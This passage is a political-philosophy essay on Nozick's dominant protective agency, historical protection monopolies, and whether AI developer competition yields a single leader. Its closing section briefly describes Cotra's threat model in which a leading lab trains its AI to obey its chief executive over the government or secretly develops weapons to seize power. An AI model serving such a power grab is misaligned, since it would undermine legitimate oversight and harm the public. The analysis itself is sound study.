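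Their model offers an explanation. Groups go out to sell drugs from time to time, and if two meet in an area, the later one takes a loss and leaves. Suppose the best area is worth 10 to a group, its usual area is worth 6, and it loses 2 in a clash. By trying the best area first, the group gains 4 if the area is empty and loses 2 if it is occupied, so the area is worth trying unless it is occupied more than two-thirds of the time. When all the groups are very active, each expects to find the others' areas occupied and keeps to its own. When they are less active, the best area is often free, so several groups try it and sometimes clash.

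If this is right, a police operation that makes gangs less active could increase violence in the most profitable areas. The evidence is limited, because Campana and colleagues describe correlations and do not show what caused them. Their measure of control also treats a group's run as unbroken by days without recorded crime, so an area where the police make few arrests could appear to be under one group's control when it isn't.

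The pattern matters for Nozick's argument because it suggests that a territory can be too valuable for rivals to let one of them control it. It also shows why the most violent places may be those where no one has become dominant.

### A company that became a ruler

The English East India Company is the clearest case of a firm that came to govern a territory. It received a royal charter in 1600 as a trading company and kept soldiers to guard its posts in India. In 1757, it defeated the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The Company used this money to pay troops, who helped it conquer more land. By the early 19th century, its army was larger than Britain's.

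This growth fits Hirshleifer's model, in which income from land funds the force that takes more land. The people of Bengal had not chosen the Company for better protection, and they could not pay their taxes to a competitor instead.

The Company also depended on an outside state from the beginning. The Crown chartered it and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia, and the British navy and army helped it against France and other enemies. The Company defeated many rulers in India but could not resist the British state. Parliament began to regulate its rule there in 1773, and after a rebellion in 1857, the Crown took over its territory and army.

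Today's licensed security companies have developed differently. Large countries have thousands of them, and although some are much larger than others, customers don't all have to move to the biggest. If guards from two companies disagree about who owns a building, a court decides and the police enforce the ruling, so the client of a small company can win even if the other company has ten times as many guards. The law prevents the fights that made the weaker agency's policy worth less in Nozick's account.

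### Whether European states began as rackets

Apart from today's licensed companies, most of these protectors took money by threatening people. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that the kings who built Europe's states did the same. A racketeer creates a danger and then charges people to reduce it. Tilly thought governments often did this too, since they started many of the wars they protected their subjects from, and their own soldiers and tax collectors could be a threat.

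In his account, rulers needed money to defeat their competitors. To raise it, they had to tax people, borrow from merchants and disarm local lords who might resist. This required officials, courts and treasuries, which remained after the wars ended. Rulers mostly wanted to win wars and had not planned to create national states. Ordinary people also influenced the result, because when they resisted taxes strongly enough, rulers granted them rights and assemblies in return.

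According to Boix's summary of Tilly's argument, Europe had about 200 states, principalities and city-states in 1450 and about 25 in 1830. Even after nearly four centuries of war, no state ruled all of Europe, and each remaining state held a monopoly within its own territory.

Comparisons with other continents offer some support. The political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argued that African rulers had less reason to fight over land because it was sparsely populated, and that this helps explain why states there remained weak. Miguel Centeno made a related argument about Latin America, where countries fought fewer wars and paid for them largely by borrowing abroad. Neither comparison can separate the effects of war from those of other differences between the continents, such as colonial rule.

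Tilly's theory also has gaps. He explained differences between states by how much coercion and capital their rulers could draw on. Boix objects that coercion is not a resource like money, and that the theory does not explain why rich areas such as northern Italy stayed divided into small states instead of expanding. England, which Tilly considers rich in both coercion and capital, also fits his predictions poorly. The historian Joseph Strayer traced the modern state to administrative institutions that began to develop before gunpowder transformed war. If he is right, good administration may have helped rulers win wars as much as wars forced them to build it.

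A state can also begin without a racketeer. In Boix's model, producers can pay for their own defences and govern themselves if they are roughly equal in wealth. This is more hopeful than Konrad and Skaperdas's model, in which self-governing villages could not survive among lords. But a defence fund that all its members control is different from a market of competing agencies.

Tilly's thesis is therefore more convincing as an account of how European states grew than as a general theory of where states come from. It also gives less reason to think that a protector becomes dominant by serving people well. Nozick's agency wins clients because it can defend them, while Tilly's kings won territory and then had to bargain with people who could not leave.

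### Comparing the outcomes

| Case | Protectors at the start and the end | What drove the change | Could clients switch? | Outside state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, c. 930–1264 | About 40 chieftaincies, then five families, then one king | Families collected chieftaincies, then fought | Farmers could, until one lord held their district | Norway, which became decisive in the 1240s |
| Sicily, 19th century | Many mafia families, each with its own area | Weak policing and valuable crops created demand | Hardly ever | Italy from 1861, with few police |
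| Russia, 1990s | Many gangs and firms, then many firms under the state | Gangs bought legal businesses and the state recovered | Sometimes | Weak at first, then stronger |
| Eastern Congo | Many armed groups, some of which settled and taxed a site | Mineral prices rose | No | Weak, and its own army also taxed people |
| Medellín | Several hundred gangs, with larger groups above them | Gangs governed more to protect drug sales | Only by moving | Strong, and growing stronger |
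| India under the East India Company | Many rulers and trading companies, then one company, then the Crown | Taxes paid for conquest | No | Britain, which finally took over |
| Licensed security firms today | Many | Courts and police prevent fights between firms | Yes | Strong |
| Europe, 1450–1830 | About 200 states, then about 25 | War and the taxes that paid for it | Only by moving | None |

Local monopolies are common in the table, but no private protector took over a large territory and kept it. The East India Company came closest. Iceland and India came under foreign monarchs, while Russia's own government regained control. An outside state influenced the result in every case except Europe's, so the table contains hardly any evidence about what competing protectors would do if left alone for centuries.

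Only two of the cases are much like Nozick's market, where clients choose their protector. Iceland's farmers could change chieftain, and customers of licensed firms can change company. The number of protectors fell to a handful in Iceland. It stays high in the licensed market because a state already has final authority there. This is consistent with Nozick's prediction, but one society of 60,000 people can't establish a general rule.

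These cases are also a biased sample, because wars and rackets leave court records, sagas and police files, while an arrangement that quietly kept the peace may leave no records. Writers sympathetic to anarchy have the opposite bias. Leeson's *Anarchy Unbound* cites pirate crews that elected their captains and agreed on written rules before sailing, and Somalia, where 14 of 18 measures of welfare improved after the government collapsed in 1991. Leeson warns that such examples do not show how other stateless societies would develop. Comparing Somalia with its former dictatorship also gives little evidence of how many protectors would survive.

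Medellín has hundreds of protectors if each gang counts separately, but far fewer if gangs that answer to the same organisation count as one. Under Nozick's test, the number depends on whose decision prevails when two gangs disagree, and that can change from one year to the next without any gang disappearing.

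## Forbidding risky private enforcement and compensating those forbidden

Even when nearly everyone is subject to one agency's decisions, a few independents may live among its clients. If an independent thinks a client has robbed her, she investigates the case herself, perhaps by a very poor method, and punishes whoever she finds guilty. Nozick has to show that the agency may stop her without violating her rights, since otherwise it can't have the final say over the use of force. He also has to show that it then owes her protection. He argues for both in chapters 4 and 5 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

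The agency could try to keep independents away from its clients. Clients might bar from their land anyone who had not given up the right to punish them. But the agency's territory would then have holes in it, and an independent with a helicopter could still reach a client. Alternatively, the agency could let independents punish and act only against those who turn out to have punished wrongly, but that would be too late for a client who had been wrongly killed. So Nozick asks whether the agency may step in before the punishment, when it doesn't yet know whether its client is guilty.

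### Why people may not simply pay for the harm they do

He first asks, more generally, why anyone should forbid people from doing something to you without your consent if they then pay you *full compensation*. Full compensation is an amount that leaves you no worse off than if the act had not happened.

One reason not to let people act first and compensate later is that the person who acts would keep the whole gain. Suppose a builder would pay up to $500 to cut down a neighbour's tree, and the neighbour would accept $200. If the builder has to ask first, they will settle on a price between $200 and $500. If he may cut first and pay afterwards, he pays $200 and keeps the other $300. Nozick sees no reason why one side should get all the benefit of an exchange.

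The other main reason is fear. Someone may think a neighbour was lucky to slip, break an arm and win $2,000 in court, but would spend an anxious month after hearing that a stranger might break their own arm and pay them $2,000 for it. An attacker could also compensate the victim for this fear. But if the rules allowed assault with payment, people who were never attacked would be afraid too, and no particular attacker would owe them anything. Nozick thinks this justifies forbidding assault. He would not say the same about taking someone's car and paying for all the inconvenience, because few people would dread that.

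Forbidding everything people have not agreed to would go too far in the other direction. People would face punishment for accidents. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance whom an act will affect, or finding out would take more effort than the act is worth. Nozick would allow some of these acts with payment afterwards if they don't cause fear and their benefits are great enough. He admits he has no precise rule for how great the benefits must be.

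Acts that only might cause harm are harder to judge. In the natural-rights tradition, violating someone's rights is wrong however small the harm, even if it is only stealing a pin. But if every tiny chance of harm also violated someone's rights, people could do very little. A railway may put a passer-by in as much danger as a stranger who plays Russian roulette on them using a gun with enough empty chambers. Nozick can't find a principled way to say how much risk is too much. He lists three responses to a risky act: forbid it even if it turns out to be harmless, allow it if the person pays anyone they actually harm, or allow it if they pay everyone they put at risk.

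### The principle of compensation

Forbidding a risky act can also be unfair to the person forbidden. An epileptic might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone, and nobody can tell in advance which epileptic drivers are harmless. In a society that depends on cars, a ban puts that person at a serious disadvantage, and taxis or a chauffeur cost money. Nozick thinks the people the ban makes safer should help pay those costs. But he doesn't think people owe anything to a stranger they stop from playing Russian roulette on them.

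To separate these cases, he first considers requiring compensation only for bans on important activities that almost everyone does, such as driving. But this test depends too much on how people describe an activity. For example, playing Russian roulette on others can also be described as having fun, which almost everyone does.

He therefore compares the person's position under the ban with the normal situation. The *principle of compensation* covers people who are "disadvantaged by being forbidden to do actions that only might harm others". Those who impose the ban for their own safety must compensate these people for the disadvantages it causes.

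Not every loss counts as a disadvantage. A manufacturer forbidden to use a dangerous but efficient process loses money, but has no claim to compensation if other ways of making a living remain. Nozick thinks compensation is perhaps due to a manufacturer who could make a living only from that process, and to someone whose only possible enjoyment is playing Russian roulette on others with a gun of 100,000 chambers, though he calls both suppositions extravagant.

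Nozick argues that people who want a ban, unlike the builder in the tree example, do not have to buy the other person's agreement. Someone who pays another person not to endanger them gets nothing they would have lacked if that person had never existed. He calls this an unproductive exchange and gives the protection racket as an example. The person under the ban can therefore claim enough to make up for the disadvantage, but not the highest price they could have bargained for.

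The agency's duty to protect independents depends on a principle that Nozick leaves vague. He has no worked-out theory of what counts as a disadvantage, and he says he is "not completely comfortable" using the principle.

### Who may judge how others punish

Any system that punishes people will sometimes punish the innocent. Stricter safeguards make this rarer, but they also let more guilty people go free and so deter less crime. A court that released nine out of ten convicted people at random would avoid nine-tenths of its wrongful punishments, but few people would want to live under it. People weigh the risk of wrongful punishment against the risk of crime differently, so even reasonable people will prefer different procedures. Nozick concludes that they must tolerate procedures about as safe as their own but may forbid much riskier ones.

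He argues that everyone has a right to see evidence that a procedure is reliable and fair before others use it on them, and may resist until they have seen it. Clients can ask their agency to exercise this right for them. The agency will publish a list of the procedures it accepts and punish anyone who uses an unreliable one on a client. But it may not forbid a procedure just because it has not approved it, since no individual has that right to give to an agency. If individuals did have it, a criminal could refuse to approve any procedure and then punish anyone who tried to enforce the law.

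The agency may also halt a punishment while it investigates. If it finds its client guilty, it lets the punishment go ahead. It may have to compensate the punisher for the delay, but it can recover the money from a client who falsely claimed to be innocent.

Suppose, though, that an independent decides by reading tea leaves that a client is guilty, punishes him, and he happens to be guilty. It is unclear which of his rights, if any, she has violated. If she has violated none, the agency has no right of his to enforce against her.

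Nozick therefore offers a second argument, based on what the punisher knows. If someone knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition holds, they may not do it until they have established that the condition holds, from the best position they can feasibly get into. Everyone knows that punishing a person violates their rights unless they are guilty. The tea-leaf reader has not properly checked for guilt, so she acts wrongly in punishing someone even when she guesses right. Nozick adds that anyone who has properly established that she acted wrongly may punish her.

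The independent has these rights too. In an example from Sanders, Joe Bock uses tea leaves to find out who stole his rocking chair. He thinks the agency down the street is dangerous because the verdicts of its lengthy trials so often differ from what he reads in the leaves. Joe has the right to resist a trial that really is unreliable, but the agency believes its trials are reliable and will punish him if he resists.

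Joe and the agency may both act on their own judgment, but only the agency is strong enough to do so against everyone. Nozick calls this a *de facto* monopoly, one that exists in practice even though the agency claims no right that others lack. The agency can also promise its clients that it will punish anyone who uses on them a procedure it rejects. No smaller agency can promise that, which helps the dominant one attract clients.

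The agency's monopoly is limited in that, according to Nozick, it may not interfere when two independents settle a quarrel by a method they both accept. Rothbard, in the critique republished by the Mises Institute, wrongly accuses Nozick of letting the agency ban such settlements.

The agency also has trouble with large numbers of independents who are each only slightly dangerous. Together they might frighten everyone, but somebody would have to decide which of them must stop. Nozick says that no individual has the right to decide this, so clients can't give that right to an agency. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart proposed a principle that might help: people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe the others their share of the effort. Nozick replies with an example of a neighbourhood whose 365 adults take turns entertaining each other over loudspeakers, one day each. He argues that someone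 who has enjoyed a few of the broadcasts does not therefore have to give up a day to take a turn.

### How the ban leads to a minimal state

Once the agency forbids independents to punish its clients, independents can no longer deter a client who wants to rob them. This is a serious disadvantage, so the clients who benefit from the ban owe them compensation. Nozick expects that the cheapest way to compensate independents will be to protect them against the agency's clients. The alternative is to leave them defenceless and pay for every theft and assault afterwards. If that were cheaper, he argues, people in general would save their money to cover their losses instead of buying protection.

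The agency must cover the price of a basic policy for each independent, minus what she used to spend protecting herself and whatever else she can spare without hardship, so some independents may still pay part of the price. In the invented example below, a basic policy costs $600 a year.

| Independent | Money already spent on self-protection | Further amount she can spare | Amount the agency must cover |
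|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter with a guard dog | $150 | $100 | $350 |
| Farmer who keeps watch at night | $0 | $100 | $500 |
| Wealthy merchant with a guard dog | $150 | $450 or more | $0 |

The agency pays more for the farmer than for the carpenter because the farmer lost sleep protecting herself. The ban lets her sleep again but gives her no money to buy a policy. If 950 clients had to support 50 independents like the carpenter, they would pay $17,500 a year in total, or about $18 each.

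An agency that only imposed the ban would be an ultraminimal state, and it becomes a minimal state when it also protects the independents. Its clients then pay for the independents' protection. Nozick regards this as compensation for a disadvantage the clients have caused, although it looks like redistribution. Agencies could also sell a cheaper policy that did not protect clients against private punishment. People who bought it would owe the independents nothing, but Nozick expects nearly everyone to want the fuller policy.

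The protection is not universal. It covers independents only in their disputes with clients, so an independent who is robbed by another independent has no claim on the agency. This matters little if independents are rare.

A bigger weakness is that Nozick shows why the agency *ought* to compensate independents, but not why doing so would serve its own interests. He assumes that people generally do what morality requires, and admits that his explanation would be more convincing if it included other incentives. Independents who can no longer fight back would have difficulty collecting what the agency owes them.

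### Whether bans on risk have a stopping point

Warren argues that Nozick's attempt to justify the state fails at every step. Rothbard is especially alarmed by the ban on risky enforcement. He thinks people may use force only against someone who is committing an overt act of aggression. If risk alone can justify force, he sees nothing to stop a minimal state from becoming totalitarian. Because people commit more crimes when drunk, a government could ban alcohol and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. It could also lock up teenagers from a group with a high crime rate until they were older.

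Nozick has a good reply in chapter 6. He distinguishes dangers that are already under way from dangers that depend on a further decision to do wrong. Suppose a country has begun the countdown for a weapon that might conquer its neighbour or might do nothing. Nozick allows the neighbour to attack first in this case, but not to attack a country that is merely growing stronger, even if the chance of eventual conquest is the same, because that country has not yet decided to attack anyone.

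The teenagers have not decided to attack anyone either, so Nozick's distinction protects them. It also protects most drinkers. A drunk driver may cause a crash without meaning to, but a government could forbid drunk driving and still allow drinking. The distinction does not protect an independent who is about to punish a client on the evidence of tea leaves, because the independent has already made the dangerous decision.

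Under the same distinction, the agency may not forbid people to join a competitor just because it might become dangerous. The distinction also bears on proposals to ban independent AI development. Nozick also says the public must compensate anyone it locks up as a precaution, perhaps by housing them in something like a resort hotel. He concludes that there is little room, if any, for such detention.

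Rothbard's rule does not settle whether the agency may stop the independent from punishing a client. Her punishment is aggression if the client is innocent, and the agency has to decide what to do before it knows whether he is.

Rothbard also argues, following Roy Childs, that nobody can measure such risks outside cases like lotteries and roulette wheels. The agency doesn't need an exact figure to see that reading tea leaves is a less reliable way to determine guilt than a careful trial. But when its procedure and another serious one disagree, the agency decides which is more reliable, and it has an obvious reason to favor its own. Childs asks what would restrain a monopoly that judges its own procedures. Nozick's principles specify when it would be acting wrongly, but they create no independent body to stop it.

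### Whether procedural rights exist and payment can justify a ban

According to Rothbard, a genuine right requires only that other people leave you alone. He thinks a right to a careful trial isn't genuine because it requires skilled people to provide one, much as a right to a living wage requires someone to pay it. But people can respect Nozick's procedural right by not punishing anyone, and they need to provide a careful trial only if they want to punish.

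The argument about the punisher's knowledge avoids this dispute but has its own gap. Nozick says an agency has only the rights its clients give it, so if a guilty client has no right to a reliable procedure, the agency must rely on a general right to punish people who punish carelessly. Nozick states that everyone has this right, but he does not derive it from anything in Locke's state of nature.

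The legal theorist Randy Barnett, whom Rothbard quotes, objects that "compensation does not make an aggression permissible". On this view, the agency either has the right to stop the independent and owes her nothing, or lacks that right and must leave her alone. Nozick considered this dilemma and thinks it overlooks a third possibility, a right to forbid something only if one compensates the person forbidden for the resulting disadvantage.

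The example of the epileptic driver makes that possibility attractive. Letting the person drive endangers others, while a ban without compensation makes one person bear the burden of everyone else's safety. But the example may be persuasive partly because roads are public. If all roads were private, as some libertarians want, an owner could turn away epileptic drivers under ordinary property rights. Nobody owns the dispute between a client and an independent in that way, so the agency's right to forbid the independent's private enforcement needs a separate defence.

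Rothbard also doubts that anyone could work out the right amount of compensation. He argues that only the person concerned knows how much they have lost, and that perhaps no payment could console a committed anarchist who has to watch a state emerge. Nozick can reply that the agency owes compensation only for a disadvantage compared with normal life, so it need not pay for grief. This makes the amount easier to estimate, but it again relies on a theory of disadvantage, which Nozick doesn't have.

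Nozick allows compensation in money or in kind and explains how to calculate both, so another of Rothbard's complaints, that Nozick never considers paying in cash, is mistaken. Childs makes a better point when he says that people who want a different protector are compensated with the services of the one they are trying to avoid. Even if they refuse those services, the ban still applies to them.

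### Whether competition would return

Childs (1977), in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, argues that Nozick's own reasoning leads from the minimal state back to anarchy. In a part of the argument that Rothbard quotes, Childs says that compensating independents raises the agency's price, so some clients leave. If the agency has to compensate those former clients too, its price rises again and more leave, until only a few wealthy enthusiasts will pay for it.

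In the example of 1,000 people, the extra cost is $18 per client when there are 50 independents like the carpenter, $39 when there are 100, and $88 when there are 200. Nozick anticipated that clients might leave to free ride on the compensation. Those who can comfortably afford a policy would get no compensation if they left. The others would still have to pay what they could for a policy that protected them only against paying clients. Each departure would leave fewer paying clients for that policy to cover, which would make free riding less attractive.

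This reply limits the spiral but does not rule it out. A client who can spare only $250 has a reason to leave a policy that costs $600. The price might settle after a modest rise if a tenth of the population is in that position, but the agency could lose nearly all of its income if most people are.

Childs's other argument does not depend on prices. Suppose a new agency copies the minimal state's procedures and lets the state observe its trials. The state can't call this agency riskier than itself, so if the agency's procedures are dangerous enough to forbid, the state's are too. Otherwise, the state must let the agency operate, and others can follow. The new agency may also be cheaper, because it has not forbidden anyone to enforce their rights and so has nobody to compensate.

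*La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo* (Cofone, 2013) answers Childs by arguing that security is a public good. Patrols that deter burglars also help people who do not pay for them, so competing agencies might provide too little protection. That could be a good reason to want a state, but it fits badly with Nozick's principles. He denies that someone may throw books into people's houses and then make them pay, even if they like the books.

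A defence closer to Nozick's text is that even identical procedures sometimes produce different verdicts. The state and the newcomer must then fight or accept a common judge, as in his original account of competing agencies. If the newcomer accepts the state's ruling, customers can choose between firms but still live under one final authority. If it refuses, its clients may face a state that can overrule it by force. Childs therefore gives a better reason to expect several firms than several final authorities.

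However, he is right about what the state may forbid. Nozick accepts that competitors may enter the market, but he expects the dominant agency to distrust even the "same" procedures when others run them. The agency would have no right to ban a competitor that is just as reliable, even though it would be strong enough to do so.

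## Whether competition among AI developers produces one leader

Nozick's dominant agency can overrule a competitor because it is stronger than everyone else in its territory. People who expect AI to have one winner often mean something weaker, perhaps that one company will get most of the customers or that its models will stay better than anyone else's. A company could have both and still be unable to make its rivals obey it.

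Even if 80 percent of the people who use AI use one company's models, that company can't stop the rest from using something else, and it may lose its own customers quickly. Grogan (2026) notes in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a business can switch from one developer's model to another's in an afternoon. A company with no customers but much better models might be more dangerous, because it could use them to design weapons or break into its rivals' computers. Whether it could override everyone else would depend on how decisive better AI is in a conflict, which market share doesn't measure.

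### Training costs, chips and staff

Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, points out that an AI model costs a lot to develop and little to copy, and that it can improve as more people use it. These are common reasons to expect a natural monopoly. Suppose training costs a company $1 billion a year and serving each customer costs $10. If one company serves all 100 million customers, its cost per customer is $20. If two companies share them equally, each has to train its own model, and the cost rises to $30. With four equal companies, it is $50. A company with more customers can therefore charge a price that would ruin a smaller one.

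OpenAI's training costs rose from about $43,000 for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about $500 million for GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, according to estimates that Grogan collects. But a model soon becomes outdated, so an AI company has to keep investing, unlike a railway, which can wait for a newcomer to go bankrupt once it has laid its track. A rival with enough money can enter with the next generation of models.

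High costs better explain why there are few developers than why there would be only one. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls.

Customers could help a leading AI developer stay ahead by giving it feedback to train on. In Nozick's market, they help the leader in another way, because a weaker agency's policy loses value as people join its rival. Most uses of AI don't work like that, since a model writes a letter just as well after other people switch to a better one. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might use feedback to pull ahead of open-weight ones. When people run a model on their own machines, its developer normally sees much less of what they do with it.

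Chips and researchers are scarce too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one person from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. Small developers can't match such offers, but a rich rival can, and the people it hires from the leader bring their knowledge with them.

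### How a lead of a few months could become overwhelming

In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gives a different reason to expect one leader. Cotra thinks people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. For example, when AI can find flaws in important software very quickly, developers need AI to repair them in time.

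The leading AI companies have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. Cotra thinks this could change if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean much more progress. Cotra warns that if Anthropic were the leader, for example, people might have to rely entirely on its AI, Claude, to protect them from Claude itself, because neither governments nor other companies' AI would be good enough to do so.

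For example, two developers might each make one month of progress per month, with the leader three months ahead. The leader then automates its research and works ten times as fast. The follower can do the same three months later, when its models are as good as the leader's were when it automated.

| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's progress | Follower's progress | Lead, in months of normal progress |
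|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 23 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 | 30 |
| 6 | 63 | 33 | 30 |

The follower always stays three months behind the leader, but once both developers have sped up, three months of work produces two and a half years of normal progress. If normal progress doubles some useful ability every year, the leader begins 19 percent ahead and ends up almost six times as good as the follower.

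The result depends heavily on what the follower can do in the meantime. If it can rent the leader's models and work four times as fast with them, it needs only about three weeks to automate its own research, and the lead settles at seven and a half months of progress. The follower wouldn't have this help if the leader kept its best models to itself. On the other hand, research might never go ten times as fast, because experiments need chips and the leader can't get more of those by having better ideas. If the leader's research kept speeding up beyond ten times, its lead would keep growing too.

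Cotra describes two ways a company could turn such a lead into power. The police and the army might depend on its AI, which the company could have trained to obey its chief executive instead of the government. Or the company might keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Either could give the company something like the power of Nozick's dominant agency. To threaten the military, however, the company would have to build and test the weapons as well as design them before the government stepped in.

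### What keeps rivals close together

So far no company has pulled far ahead of the others. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as another of Anthropic's models. A few weeks later, Anthropic set a record of 174 with Claude Fable 5.2.

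Open-weight models limit how much a leader can withhold, but in 2023 they were far behind. The research firm SemiAnalysis gives Meta's Llama 2 a score of 39.9 on a set of tests where OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had almost matched GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that in October 2026 only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro on another index, 58 to 55. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, released the model's weights in November.

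Interconnects nevertheless describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. If open models keep catching up, no developer has a permanent monopoly on any given ability, but the best closed models stay ahead.

Followers can also imitate the leader through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. American companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this and have tried to prevent it. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved despite these defences, so Chinese progress can't depend entirely on copying. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much copying helped. How much it helped matters for Cotra's argument, because a follower can't distil a model that the leader never lets anyone else use.

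Developers may also specialise, so that different companies lead in different fields. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which a "router" sends each question to the model best suited to answer it. Several of its authors work for Martian, which sells such routing. The paper acknowledges the obstacle that people tend to use one service for everything and may never find the better specialist. Specialisation also offers little protection if one company leads in the abilities that matter most in a conflict, such as defending computers, while its rivals lead only in fields such as writing novels.

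A government could keep several suppliers by splitting its contracts among them, even if one had the best model. This would give the weaker companies money to continue their research. But Cotra argues that it would be hard to keep several companies at exactly the same level, and that a closer race leaves each company less time to make its AI safe.

Governments can also reduce the number of suppliers. In February 2026, the US government excluded Anthropic from its contracts. According to Grogan, the company had refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The episode shows that a leading developer could not simply impose its terms on the state. But the government could probably do without Anthropic's models because other companies offered similar ones. Doing so would have been much harder if Anthropic's AI had been its only adequate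 defence.

### What leaderboards show about catching up

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study whether competition makes developers more alike. In their model, each developer divides its investment among several abilities, such as coding and mathematics, and users compare its answers with those of its rivals. With one rival and two abilities, a developer's payoff is

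w₁σ(a₁ − b₁) + w₂σ(a₂ − b₂) − cost.

Here a₁ and a₂ are the developer's levels of two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are its rival's, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are how much each ability counts. The function σ converts a lead into the chance that users prefer the developer's answer. That chance is 50 percent when neither developer leads.

Developers that are equally good at turning investment into each ability can end up with the same mix of abilities, while developers with different strengths may specialise. In one example, the two abilities count equally, and each developer gets four times as much from investing in its own strength as its rival would. Each then invests only in its strength and wins two-thirds of the comparisons on that ability. A small investment in the other ability would return only half of what it cost.

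Raman and colleagues also show that followers must catch up when the returns on extra investment shrink to almost nothing for every developer, while followers keep improving where they are behind. The leader then slows down and the others close the gap. Cotra rejects the assumption of shrinking returns, because a better model could make the next improvement easier to find.

The developers in this model also think only about the current period, and winning doesn't give them more to invest. So the model leaves out the feedback in Hirshleifer's account, where extra land supported more soldiers and let a small lead grow. Its reassuring result applies to an industry in which research gets harder for the leader and success doesn't pay for more research.

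Raman and colleagues studied what has happened in practice using ratings from LM Arena, where people compare different models' answers. Their data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They focused on eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

Developers improved most where they were furthest behind. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next model, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers in this part of the study. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53 percent, and its advantage over the fiftieth shrank by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. A 100-point advantage means that people prefer the leader's answer about 64 percent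 of the time.

Some differences lasted. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was better than its overall level would suggest in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models, for instance, were relatively good at creative writing and relatively weak at coding and mathematics.

Usage also became less concentrated. Raman and colleagues measured this by the *effective number* of developers, which is how many equally popular developers would produce the same concentration. If one developer has 70 percent of the usage and three others have 10 percent each, the effective number is about 1.9. On OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, this number became 2.7 times as large between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may spread their usage more than other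 people do.

These results are strong evidence against one company having captured the market, but weaker evidence about power. People who compare two short answers may like both, even if only one of the models could run a long research project or break into a well-defended network. Ratings could therefore converge while the gap in those abilities grew. Raman and colleagues note that their data don't show that competition caused the convergence.

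### Whether models are becoming a commodity

Grogan goes further, arguing that developing the best model gives a company no lasting advantage. The techniques are in public papers, most of the training data comes from the public internet, and each increase in spending buys a smaller lead. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost more than ten times as much to train as GPT-3, but scored only about 86 percent on a well-known test of general knowledge, compared with about 70 percent for GPT-3.5, the model in between.

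Grogan's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. It matched the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, although the head of Anthropic had predicted that frontier models would soon cost billions. Grogan also points out that OpenAI used less computing power for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and improved the model mainly through further training.

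Parts of this evidence are weaker than they look. Comparing GPT-4's cost with GPT-3's but its score with GPT-3.5's makes the extra spending look less productive than it was. An increase from 70 to 86 percent also cuts the errors by more than half, and no later model can gain more than 14 points on the same test. The $6 million covers only final training, not the earlier research and experiments. Reproducing an ability may also be cheap for a follower because the leader has already shown that it is possible. That helps explain why followers stay close to the leader, but not how they could overtake it.

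Even if models become a commodity, the large cloud companies might still dominate. Grogan thinks customers can't easily leave them, because moving huge amounts of data is slow and expensive. Microsoft has invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and both developers buy a lot of computing from their investors. Several competing models could therefore depend on a few owners of data centres.

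Grogan's argument is mostly about profit. A company three months ahead may be unable to charge much more than its rivals, since many customers will settle for a slightly older model. But someone defending a network against that company's AI can't settle for an older model so easily. So Grogan could be right that no developer will keep a monopoly on sales, and Cotra could still be right about the danger of a short lead.

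### How large the gaps are now

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

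The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it depends partly on when someone measures it. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Among earlier open-weight models, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. These figures show no clear trend.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more for protection. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a similar gap of four to seven months, based on the institute's own tests. The institute had measured six to ten months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had narrowed the gap somewhat.

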